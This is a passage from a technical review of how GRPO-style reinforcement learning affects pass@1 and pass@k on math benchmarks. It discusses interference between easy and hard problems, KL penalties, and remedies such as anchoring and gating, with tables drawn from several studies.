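GRPO lowered the score on three benchmarks but raised it on AIME 2024. Across all three models, it lowered large-k scores in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the other increase was for Llama on Minerva. The 9-point loss on AIME 2025 is a difference of only about three problems, and the 3-point gain on AIME 2024 is about one, so the 6-point loss on Minerva is better evidence. After GRPO, the 7B model also scored below the 1.5B model on AIME 2025, MATH500 and Minerva at these values of k, although its pass@1 was higher. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interference is worse in larger models, but two models from one family are too few to establish that.

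### From code to prose on Minerva

There is a plausible account of what the model lost on Minerva. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing Python code and sometimes by reasoning in prose. To estimate the accuracy of each approach, Nguyen and colleagues drew 144 responses per problem and counted any response containing the word "python" as code.

At the start of training, prose solutions were more accurate than code on the training problems, both AIME sets and MATH500, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training the models switched almost entirely to prose, including on Minerva. The switch suited most of the problems that produced the updates, but it carried over to problems where code had worked better.

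In the earlier example of coordinates and reflections, losing a method could lower coverage only if this kind of transfer occurred. Still, the evidence is observational. Nguyen and colleagues offer the switch as a hypothesis for the loss on Minerva, but they did not test whether a model trained to keep using code would avoid that loss. Single-attempt success rose even with the switch, with the 7B model's pass@1 on Minerva going from 11.60 to 29.40.

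### Clipping, KL penalties and SELF

GRPO's clipping is supposed to keep the model from changing too much in one step, but it applies only to tokens in the current batch, so it does little to restrain changes on other problems. In the runs by Nguyen and colleagues, the rate at which traces moved outside the permitted range stayed stable for training traces but kept growing on the probing set, where clipping does not apply.

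The usual KL penalty, reverse KL, does little to protect rare traces because it averages the difference between the trained model and the base model over traces that the trained model produces. A trace that the trained model has stopped producing has almost no effect on that average.

Suppose the base model gives a common solution a probability of 0.95 and a rare one 0.05. If training cuts the rare one to 0.0001, the reverse KL is about 0.051, and it would be hardly any higher if the rare solution vanished. Forward KL, which averages over the base model's traces rather than the trained model's, is 0.26 in the same case and grows without limit as the rare solution's probability approaches zero.

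Nguyen and colleagues ran GRPO without any KL penalty, so they argued against reverse KL but did not test it. Other groups have tested the penalty, with conflicting results. It did not preserve coverage in the runs by Yue and colleagues or by Yang. But Plyusov and colleagues found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 from 64.1 to 72.0, above the base model's 70.5, and left pass@1 almost unchanged. Reverse KL can therefore help in some set-ups, even though it is poorly suited to protecting rare traces.

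Before training on a problem, SELF generates one greedy response, taking the most likely token at every step. If that response is correct, SELF leaves the problem out of the reward update, which filters out problems the model already solves easily. SELF also adds a small forward KL term, which in practice means continuing to train on the base model's own responses.

At the largest k, SELF beat GRPO in all 12 comparisons and the base model in nine. Its pass@1 was usually close to GRPO's, and at worst 2.1 points lower. The greedy responses take extra time to generate, but skipping the solved problems saves about as much time.

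This intervention shows that the loss of coverage under GRPO is avoidable in these models. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the published comparison changes both the choice of problems and the penalty. The forward KL term would be expected to preserve old solutions even if training on easy problems played no part in losing them. It would also be expected to keep the probing responses more likely under SELF, as was observed.

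### Mixing easy and hard problems

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of easy problems more directly by adding them to a fixed set of hard ones. They chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts at each, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They then trained the model with GRPO on these problems alone, or together with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. Another run used problems that it solved about 60% of the time.

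Adding the easy problems sped up progress on the hard set at first. Then pass@32 on the hard set levelled off, while it kept rising in the run without easy problems. The model learned to solve fewer hard problems when the added problems were easier.

The table gives final scores on the hard training problems, in percent. In the runs with prefixes, the model also received the beginning of a written solution for part of the training, but all runs were tested without prefixes.

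| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 |
| Hard only | 13.55 | 32.89 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 |
| Hard with prefixes | 15.50 | 42.53 |
| Hard with prefixes + 256 easy | 14.32 | 38.93 |
| Hard with prefixes + 1,000 easy | 13.98 | 36.42 |

Adding 256 easy problems lowered pass@16 on the hard set by 9 points. The mixed runs still finished well above the starting model, so this interference reduced how much the model improved on hard problems but didn't make it worse than before training. This result differs from the pass@k inversion in the runs by Nguyen and colleagues.

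Some of the gap may also come from less practice on hard problems, because adding easy problems leaves room for fewer hard ones if the batch size is fixed. That would explain slower progress, but it doesn't explain well why the mixed run was ahead early on and then stalled. With 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 dropped much further than with 256, while pass@16 stayed about the same. This suggests that the model still found solutions to a similar number of hard problems but did not become reliable at them.

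The easy problems helped on AIME 2025, where pass@1 was 57.19 after training on the mixture with 256 easy problems and 49.58 after training on hard problems alone. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would prefer the mixture.

Qu and colleagues then trained the model on just two problems, one hard and one easy. They compared related and unrelated easy problems, chosen by how similar their text was to the hard problem's and matched with each other for difficulty. With an unrelated easy problem, the model learned the easy problem quickly but took much longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of a related easy problem. Its text reports slightly faster learning, but a figure caption reports that the hard problem took many more steps to learn than it did alone.

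Because only the partner changed, this is good evidence that one problem can slow learning on another. It does not confirm the gradient explanation, because Qu and colleagues chose the partners by text similarity, not gradient similarity. Unrelated problems might be expected to have nearly perpendicular gradients, with K close to zero, and so to have little effect on each other. But they can still conflict over habits that apply to any problem, such as how long to keep working before answering.

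### Starting the model partway through a solution

If success on hard problems falls because the model produces too few correct traces for them, producing more should help. Qu and colleagues took a solution to each hard problem, usually written by a person, and found the shortest opening from which the model could finish correctly at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of versions of the problems with and without these openings. They trained the model only on its continuation, so it did not learn to reproduce the opening.

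Guidance raised pass@16 on the unguided hard problems from 32.89 to 42.53. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the full solutions gave only 12.37, so seeing the solutions was not enough. Training directly on pass@k did not help with these problems either. Guidance also reduced the drop in pass@16 caused by adding 256 easy problems, from 9.1 points to 3.6.

This fits the account by Schaul and colleagues. In their model, the plateau disappears if problems stop sharing parameters or if the link between low success and slow learning is weakened. The prefixes do only the second. This isn't conclusive, because guided training also provides extra practice on the hard problems and some information about how to solve them.

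Part of the benefit depends on the model revisiting the opening steps it is given. When Qu and colleagues instructed it to continue without repeating or referring to those steps, it did better on guided problems but worse on unguided ones. Revisiting the steps probably helps the model learn to reach a similar point on its own.

Learning hard problems can also lower success on easy ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO. When GRPO used mostly rare digits, pass@k rose at first but later declined as the classifier forgot the common ones. Starting GRPO from random parameters instead of the pretrained ones avoided the loss of coverage, whichever digits GRPO used most.

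### Mazes with a single correct path

Most math problems have many correct solutions, which makes it hard to separate interference from competition among those solutions. Plyusov and colleagues removed that competition by training a small model, with about 3 million parameters, to solve mazes that each had only one sequence of moves counted as correct. The model first learned from example paths, then trained with GRPO for 20,000 steps, using groups of 4 to 128. The team tested it on 256 mazes it had not seen.

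Under GRPO, pass@k at large k often dropped early in training and later recovered. Training on some mazes had made the model less likely to produce the right path on others. The drop and recovery resemble how performance on the hard situation changes in ray interference, although nobody measured the gradients here.

By the end of training, extra attempts hardly helped. GRPO with groups of eight reached 72.2% with one attempt and 73.4% with 256. The model solved most mazes nearly every time and almost never solved the rest, which is an extreme version of the pattern Yue and colleagues saw on Minerva.

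The team also used the focal weight to shrink updates from mazes the model mostly solved. This made the early drop smaller, and with γ = 0.5 and groups of eight, the final scores rose to 83.4% with one attempt and 84.0% with 256. This supports the idea that well-solved problems cause part of the damage. But some of the gain may come from smaller updates overall, and the maze experiments, unlike those on Qwen2.5-7B, have no run with a reduced learning rate to show how much.

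## Which problems lose coverage, and whether the loss can be avoided

If updates for easier problems lower success on harder ones, coverage should drop mainly for problems that the base model rarely solves. Success can fall somewhat on problems it often solves without affecting pass@k at large k, and pass@k is already low on problems it almost never solves. Zhou tested this by sorting problems by how often the base model solved them.

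### Four classes of problem

| Class | Base model's success per attempt | Chance of a solution within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Solved-easy | above 60% | nearly 100% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | nearly 100% |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% | above 40% |
| Out of reach | below about 0.2% | 40% or less |

Zhou used one set of base-model samples to assign problems to classes and another to measure pass@k. With a single set, a problem could enter the boundary class through a lucky success, and that success would also inflate the base model's pass@k.

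Zhou's explanation for boundary losses starts with group size. A correct solution with a probability of 1% is absent from 92.3% of groups of eight samples, so a problem with no other correct solution seldom produces an update. Meanwhile, updates for other problems may make the solution even rarer before training can reinforce it.

To calculate the effect on pass@k, Zhou assumes that after training the model always solves problems whose base success rate is above some threshold and never solves those below it. For a problem with base success rate p, pass@k then rises by (1 − p)^k if p is above the threshold and falls by 1 − (1 − p)^k if p is below it. The loss follows from this assumption and is not derived from GRPO, so support for the account has to come from the experiments.

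Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH for 1,000 updates, repeating each run with three random seeds. The anchored version of GRPO is Zhou's proposed remedy.

| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Base | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| | GRPO | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| | Anchored GRPO | 29.0 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| MATH500 | Base | 34.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
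| | GRPO | 74.1 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| | Anchored GRPO | 75.6 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 97.8 |

GRPO's average pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 0.8 points below the base model's. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 points, and three runs are too few to rule out chance. On MATH500, GRPO stayed above the base model at every k that Zhou measured.

The loss was much larger on boundary problems. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 for boundary problems by 39 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds.

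Some of Zhou's other figures make the size of this loss uncertain. One appendix table lists about 201 problems that the base model solved and GRPO lost, across all classes. The next table lists 654 in the boundary class alone, which is impossible if both tables cover the same problems. Zhou doesn't explain the difference, so neither count is safe to use.

The 39-point loss is also hard to reconcile with the small overall loss on Omni-MATH. The base model's score there rises from 39.2 to 69.1 between 16 and 256 attempts, which suggests that boundary problems are a large share of the benchmark. If they made up a quarter of it, a 39-point loss would lower the overall score by almost 10 points. Only gains on out-of-reach problems could offset that, and Zhou found hardly any correct answers to those problems after training. The 3,000 problems may differ from the benchmark in ways that explain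 the discrepancy. Still, the evidence that boundary problems lose the most coverage is more convincing than the evidence for the exact size of the loss.

### Anchoring rare problems to the base model

Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, draws eight traces from the base model for each training problem. If at least one is correct, the problem gets the usual GRPO update. If all eight are wrong, the update ignores the reward and only penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. The check is noisy: when the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight traces will be wrong about two thirds of the time. The training program therefore repeats the check every 100 steps. In Zhou's runs, about 70% of the problems were protected this way.

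Anchoring improved on GRPO in all three runs, by an average of 3.8 points at pass@1 and 4.7 points at pass@256. Pass@256 on boundary problems rose by 1.7 points instead of falling by 39. The penalty is ordinary reverse KL, which has little effect on a solution the model has already stopped producing, so it has to start before the solution disappears.

Zhou also tried several simpler methods, with one run of each.

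| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
| Random 70% of problems protected | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Problems that fail the check dropped | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Anchoring | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |
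| Anchoring of known boundary problems | 28.5 | 74.1 | +5 |

The run that stopped at step 300 had the same pass@1 as the full run. The last 700 steps lowered pass@256 by 1.8 points overall and by 23 points on boundary problems, so most of the coverage loss in this run came with no gain in pass@1.

Dropping the protected problems from training cut their coverage loss from 39 points to 12, which doesn't fit Zhou's explanation well. If boundary problems lose coverage because training seldom samples a correct solution to them, dropping them should not help, since it removes even those few successes. Perhaps the updates on those problems were themselves harmful, for instance by penalising sound steps in failed attempts. One run isn't enough to be sure, but it suggests that missed successes are only part of the cause.

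### Training on problems that are already solved

The early-stopping result fits the idea of overtraining, which Chen and colleagues developed to explain their long runs on MATH. They call an update overtraining if it works on a problem whose contribution to the chosen score has already levelled off. For pass@k, a small rise in a problem's success probability p raises its score at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

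With k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01, and practically zero at p = 1/8. Further improvement on a problem that the model already solves once in eight attempts therefore has almost no effect on pass@256.

One success in eight attempts may be luck. Allowing for that, Chen and colleagues calculate that working on a problem with no successes has about 32 times the expected benefit of working on one with a single success. Standard training increasingly works on problems the model already solves reliably. Over 20 passes through the data, the share of problems with seven or eight correct traces grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

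Saturation explains why these updates stop raising pass@256, but not why they lower it. The model can still solve the saturated problems within 256 attempts, so interference with other problems must cause most of the drop.

To find out which updates reduce coverage, Chen and colleagues trained separate models on groups with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct traces. Training only on groups with no correct traces raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Groups with more correct traces tended to produce larger losses of coverage. Unlike GRPO, this training gave each wrong trace a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so the model was still penalised when every trace in a group was wrong.

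The two studies therefore recommend opposite treatment for the hardest problems. Zhou protects them from reward updates, while Chen and colleagues give them most of the training. The difference may come from the data, since penalizing a mistake helps most when the model's alternatives are good. Chen and colleagues' base model solved most MATH problems in one attempt, but Zhou's solved only about a tenth of the Omni-MATH test problems. Nobody has tested both methods in the same setting.

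Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by its expected benefit to pass@16. Their formula gives problems with zero, one, two and three successes in eight attempts weights of about 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and problems with four or more get no update. The method also reduces the reward for correct traces to 0.3, so the table compares it with training that already gives correct traces less weight.

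| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Reduced reward, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

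Gating kept the base model's coverage and most of the gain in pass@1, which ended 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than after the full 20 epochs. Simply skipping the problems that the model mostly solves recovered much of the same coverage. The loss of coverage up to 256 attempts therefore seems largely avoidable in this setting, in exchange for a slightly lower pass@1.

### Equal base success, opposite outcomes

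How often a model solves a problem before training does not by itself predict whether it will lose the ability to solve it. Yang found two AIME 2024 problems that the base model of ProRL-1.5B solved 14 times each in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The results were consistent across two halves of ProRL's attempts, with 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and none on the second, so the difference was not sampling noise. Yang found the same kind of spread in outcomes across all 20 comparisons of trained and base models.

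This rules out Zhou's threshold, taken literally, because a threshold would have the same effect on both problems. The spread itself also lowers coverage. Suppose two problems each have a success probability of 0.01, which gives a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises one to 0.02 and lowers the other to 0.0001, average pass@1 barely changes, but average pass@256 drops to 51%.

On Yang's 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B never solved 33 that its base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, but it solved about a dozen that the base model had not. Yang argues that these 33 problems, about 3% of the set, account for the whole loss, because removing them turns a deficit of 2.0 points into a lead of 1.2. At k = 128, however, this reversal follows from arithmetic, because removing every lost problem leaves only the gains.

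Chance also produces some apparent losses. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%. But if a problem's true success probability is 1/128, a second run of 128 samples from the base model would also miss it about 37% of the time.

Repeated sampling provides better evidence. In an earlier test of ProRL with a shorter response limit, Yang found 22 lost problems and drew 4,352 attempts at each. Thirteen still had no correct answer. The trained models also tended to repeat one mistake. In the 1,060-problem test, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of responses to lost problems, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. Over 99% of the responses ended normally with an answer, so truncation did not cause these failures.

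For nine of the lost problems, Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. With the first 128 tokens, ProRL never reached the right answer. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and in 17.2% with 4,096, nearly the whole solution. On one olympiad problem, its reasoning included the need to correct for overlapping regions but then returned to the uncorrected answer, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts. Losing the right opening therefore does not fully explain ProRL's failures on these problems.

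A possible explanation is that base models fail in different ways on problems they solve equally often. If most wrong attempts give the same answer, sharpening can make that answer dominant. This is less likely when the wrong answers vary, because each one is less common. In about half of the cases Yang examined, the trained model's usual wrong answer had already been the base model's most common one.

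### What a 0/1 reward leaves undecided

Avoiding the loss also depends on what the training objective favours. A 0/1 reward leaves the mix of correct answers open, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines whether a KL penalty settles it. With penalty strength β, the best possible model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

base probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

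As β approaches zero, wrong answers disappear and correct ones keep the same relative proportions as in the base model. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. It would solve every problem that the base model can solve at all, so a KL penalty should in principle prevent any loss of coverage.

However, a neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. But it can always produce a correct sequence by repeating one token.

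With β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone and almost none on the other eight correct sequences. A model of the same kind, fitted to cover all nine, kept more variety but was correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Accuracy and variety therefore conflict in the limited model. A larger model that could represent the filtered version also collapsed when β was small, because training settled on a few answers early, so limited capacity isn't the only obstacle.

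This example has only one task, so it explains lost variety but not lost coverage, which requires a connection between problems.

### When every gain has a price

Liu builds a model with exactly this kind of connection. A policy is a mixture of strategies, with the same weights for every problem. If w_j is the weight on strategy j, and q_xj is the chance that strategy j solves problem x, then

p(x) = Σ_j w_j q_xj

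Let f_j be the average success of strategy j over all problems. Training multiplies each strategy's starting weight by exp(τf_j), where τ measures the amount of training, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Liu calls this an exponential tilt. It moves weight towards strategies that work well on average, even on problems where those strategies never work.

Liu's main theorem gives the exact condition under which shifting weight between strategies cannot raise pass@1 without lowering success on some problem. The condition is that every problem can be given a positive importance such that all strategies have the same importance-weighted success. Shifting weight then leaves the weighted total unchanged, so a gain on one problem requires a loss on another. The condition always holds if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can.

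In this example, a model has two strategies, coordinates and reflection, and training raises the weight on coordinates from 0.80 to 0.95. The table shows the effect of this shift on two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Share | Only strategy that works | Success with it | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 80% | Coordinates | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| A | Hard | 20% | Reflection | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
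| B | Easy | 70% | Coordinates | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| B | Medium | 10% | Reflection | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| B | Hard | 20% | Coordinates | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

The theorem applies to benchmark A because the two strategies are equally successful when each hard problem counts 24 times as much as an easy one. It also applies to benchmark B, because only reflection solves the medium problems. The resulting scores, in percent, are quite different.

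| Benchmark | | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before | 38.8 | 83.5 | 97.3 |
| A | After | 45.7 | 81.0 | 87.9 |
| B | Before | 35.7 | 81.5 | 96.0 |
| B | After | 40.7 | 77.2 | 97.0 |

On A, the trained model falls behind the base model as the number of attempts grows, and stays behind. Liu proves that this must happen if it is also true that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Reflection averages 2% on A, far below the base model's 38.8%, so training reduces its weight and the hardest problems become even harder to solve. On B, the coordinates strategy is the one that solves the hardest problems. The trained model is behind at ten attempts because of the medium problems, but ahead again at 100.

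The curves on B therefore cross twice. Yang and Liu both prove that two models' pass@k curves can't cross more often than the plots that show, for each model, the share of problems with a success rate below each level. Yang also proves that the pass@k curves cross at most once if a problem's success rate after training depends only on its success rate before, and if there is a single break-even level with losses on one side and gains on the other. Liu states that it is enough for problems to keep their order of difficulty. But the problems in B keep their order and the curves still cross twice, so the single break-even level is also needed.

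The two-strategy model also gives the exact trade-off between raising pass@1 and preserving success on hard problems. Suppose that training on A may not lower any problem's success rate below a fraction γ of its starting value. The best attainable pass@1 is then 0.48 − 0.092γ. If no losses are allowed (γ = 1), pass@1 stays at its starting value of 0.388. If the success rate on hard problems may fall by half, pass@1 can rise by half of the maximum gain.

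In the paper's title, Liu claims that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k, a much stronger claim than these theorems support. If, on A, coordinates also solved the hard problems 12% of the time, slightly more often than reflection, the same shift would raise success on every problem and pass@k at every k. Liu proves that the trade-off always disappears in this way when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

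A strategy doesn't even have to be that good. In another of Liu's counterexamples, each of three strategies is the best on one of three problems.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Moving 0.06 of weight from strategy 1 and 0.04 from strategy 2 to strategy 3 leaves success on problem 1 unchanged and raises it on the other two, so a versatile method can replace specialised ones without lowering success on any problem.

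Even when training must lower the success rate on some problem, pass@k can stay at least as high as the base model's. Liu gives cases in which pass@1 rises, the success rate falls on some problems, and the pass@k curves never cross, because a strategy that training makes more likely can still solve the hardest problems. These cases contradict the paper's claim that removing the crossing means giving up the entire gain in pass@1. That follows only from the stricter requirement that the success rate not fall on any problem.

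The model also leaves out several ways training might help. Each strategy's success rates are fixed, so training cannot improve how well a strategy is carried out, and no new strategies can appear. The mixture of strategies is also the same for every problem. A language model reads the problem before it starts, so it could learn to use reflection on the problems that need it and coordinates elsewhere, and success could then rise on both kinds of problem. Sharing parameters makes this harder to learn, but not impossible.

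Liu reads Zhou's results as support for the theory that ordinary GRPO makes a worse trade-off than necessary and that anchoring improves it, but that the anchored model will still fall behind the base model somewhere beyond 256 attempts. Zhou's data stop at 256 attempts, so they can't test that prediction. A more direct test would estimate the success rate on each problem before and after anchored training, with enough attempts to distinguish a real drop from a chance failure to sample a correct answer. If no problem's success rate had fallen, the trade-off in Liu's model would not apply to that training run.

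## Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

If standard training neglects the problems that decide pass@k, one remedy is to train for pass@k directly. Several groups have done this, and pass@k usually rises, but in some runs pass@1 falls, the reverse of the pattern in the earlier sections. The cause again seems to be interference between problems, but here updates for hard problems lower success on easier ones.

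### The same gradients with different weights

Applying the chain rule to 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the gradient of pass@k on a single problem:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient of pass@1 on the same problem. Training for pass@k therefore leaves the direction of each problem's own update unchanged. It only multiplies the update by a weight, which is k for a problem the model never solves and close to zero for one it nearly always solves.

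At k = 8, a problem with p = 0.05 gets a weight of 5.6 and one with p = 0.60 gets 0.013, about 430 times less. Problems with p below about 0.26 get more weight than in pass@1 training, and all others get less.

The size of ∇p also depends on p. In the softmax examples from earlier sections, raising the logit of a single correct answer increases p at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), gives kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). Pass@1 training therefore has its strongest effect on problems the model solves half the time, and pass@8 training on those it solves about one time in nine. Neither has much effect on problems the model almost never solves.

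### How the averages can conflict

Since the two gradients agree on every problem, they can conflict only in the average over problems, which the weights change.

Barakat and colleagues calculate this for a toy example with an easy and a hard problem that look alike but need different answers. The model solves the easy one with probability 0.86 and the hard one with probability 0.10. The two problems' gradients point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. Pass@1 weights them equally, so the update favors the easy problem, whose gradient is slightly larger. Pass@10 gives the hard problem a weight of 3.88 and the easy one about 0.0000002. After one large step on pass@10, success on the hard problem rises to about 0.21 and success on the easy one drops to about 0.72. Average pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while average pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46.

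For larger sets of problems, they define an agreement score. Let J₁ be average pass@1 and J_k average pass@k. The score of problem x is

a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇J₁

It is positive if improving x also tends to raise average pass@1, and negative if it tends to lower it. The average score over all problems is |∇J₁|², which cannot be negative. Writing w(x) for the pass@k weight, they show that

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = average of w(x)a(x) = (average w) × |∇J₁|² + cov(w, a)

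The two gradients conflict when this is negative. The first term is never negative, so the covariance must be negative and large enough to outweigh it. This requires that the hard problems, which have the large weights, tend to be those whose improvement lowers average pass@1. If no problem has a negative score, the gradients don't conflict at any k.

Suppose nine problems out of ten have p = 0.60 and a score of +1, and the tenth has p = 0.05 and a score of −2. The plain average is +0.7. The average with pass@8 weights is −1.1, because the nine easy problems get almost no weight. In this example, the conflict starts at k = 3.

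Barakat and colleagues also derive a value of k above which conflict is certain. Suppose that at least a share q of the problems have scores of −m or lower and success probabilities of at most ε, while all other problems have success probabilities of at least δ. The gradients then conflict whenever k exceeds

k* = 1 + ln((1 − q)G² / (qm)) / ln((1 − ε)/(1 − δ))

G² is an upper limit on the expected squared length of ∇log π, which also limits the size of any agreement score. In the ten-problem example, q = 0.1, m = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.60. If G² is 200, k* is about 8.9, so the formula guarantees conflict only from k = 9. Conflict actually begins at k = 3. The formula gives a higher value because its derivation assumes that the nine easy problems agree with average pass@1 as strongly as G² allows.

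The threshold also requires a clear gap in difficulty between the interfering problems and the rest, which real benchmarks may not have. The covariance formula doesn't require this gap, but it describes a model at one moment, and both the weights and the scores change during training. Barakat and colleagues prove that a single small enough step can raise pass@k and lower pass@1, but not that pass@1 keeps falling over a whole run.

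### Measuring the conflict in two distilled models

To see whether real models meet these conditions, Barakat and colleagues measured agreement scores in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 2,000 MATH problems, drew 32 responses to each, and kept only the problems that a model solved very rarely or nearly always. Their reported weights are for k = 32.

| Model | Hard problems | Easy problems | Average of a(x) | Average of w(x)a(x) |
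|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86 (p below 0.10) | 464 (p above 0.85) | +0.0028 | −0.0011 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29 (p below 0.05) | 627 (p above 0.85) | +0.030 | −0.274 |

In both models, most hard problems had negative scores and most easy ones had positive scores. The weights turned the average from positive to negative, even for the Qwen model, which had 22 easy problems for every hard one. For the Llama model, the average stayed negative under different cut-offs for "hard" and "easy".

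These measurements show that conflict is possible in a real model, but the set-up makes it easier to find. It excludes the roughly 70% of problems that are of medium difficulty. Those problems would have little weight at k = 32, but they normally supply much of the pass@1 gradient. Without them, that gradient comes mostly from easy problems, and the gradients from hard problems might align better with the full pass@1 gradient. The team also computed gradients only for the last hidden layer, and the Llama model's gradients on hard problems are noisy because each of those problems had only one to three correct responses.

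The evidence from code is more mixed. For a 1.5B Qwen coding model on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper, 5.6% of problem pairs had opposing gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B on 60 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the share was 23.3%. The five strongest conflicts on HumanEval were all between problems that the model solved at least 69% of the time. Pass@k training gives such problems almost no weight, so these conflicts can't explain why it can lower pass@1.

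### A training run in which pass@1 fell

Barakat and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps, each with a different random sample of 2,000 MATH problems. They trained only about 2.6 million added parameters and left the original model fixed. At each checkpoint they drew 32 responses to every problem in MATH-500 to estimate both the scores and the gradients. This time they kept problems of every difficulty. The scores are percentages, averaged over the five runs.

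| Step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.79 | 84.48 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46 | 85.03 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. The gradients of the two metrics were almost perpendicular at the start and about 104 degrees apart by the end, so the conflict developed during training. The tradeoff also got worse. Pass@8 rose by 1.2 points in the first 250 steps while pass@1 fell by 0.9, but in the next 250 steps pass@8 rose by only 0.4 points while pass@1 fell by 1.5.

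This is the most direct evidence that the mechanism operates in practice, since the scores and the gradients moved as the theory predicts. But it covers one small model, one benchmark and one value of k. There was also no matching run trained for pass@1, so other features of the set-up may have caused some of the loss.

### Rewarding sets of attempts

Practical methods for pass@k training usually work by changing the rewards. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, consider every possible set of k traces within a group of n. A set succeeds if it contains a correct trace. Each trace's reward is the share of all sets that both include it and succeed. If c of the n traces are correct, a correct one gets k/n and a wrong one gets

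(k/n) × (1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1))

Wrong traces earn a reward because some of the sets they belong to also contain a correct trace. Averaged over samples, these rewards give exactly the gradient of pass@k. The update depends on the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong traces, since a baseline can subtract any reward they share. The table gives the rewards for n = 16 and k = 8, and compares the gap with its size at k = 1, where a correct trace earns 1/16 and a wrong one earns 0.

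| Correct traces out of 16 | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Gap compared with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.233 | 4.3 times |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.4 times |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.001 times |
| 9 or more | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

With nine or more correct traces, every set of eight contains a success, so the problem teaches the model nothing.

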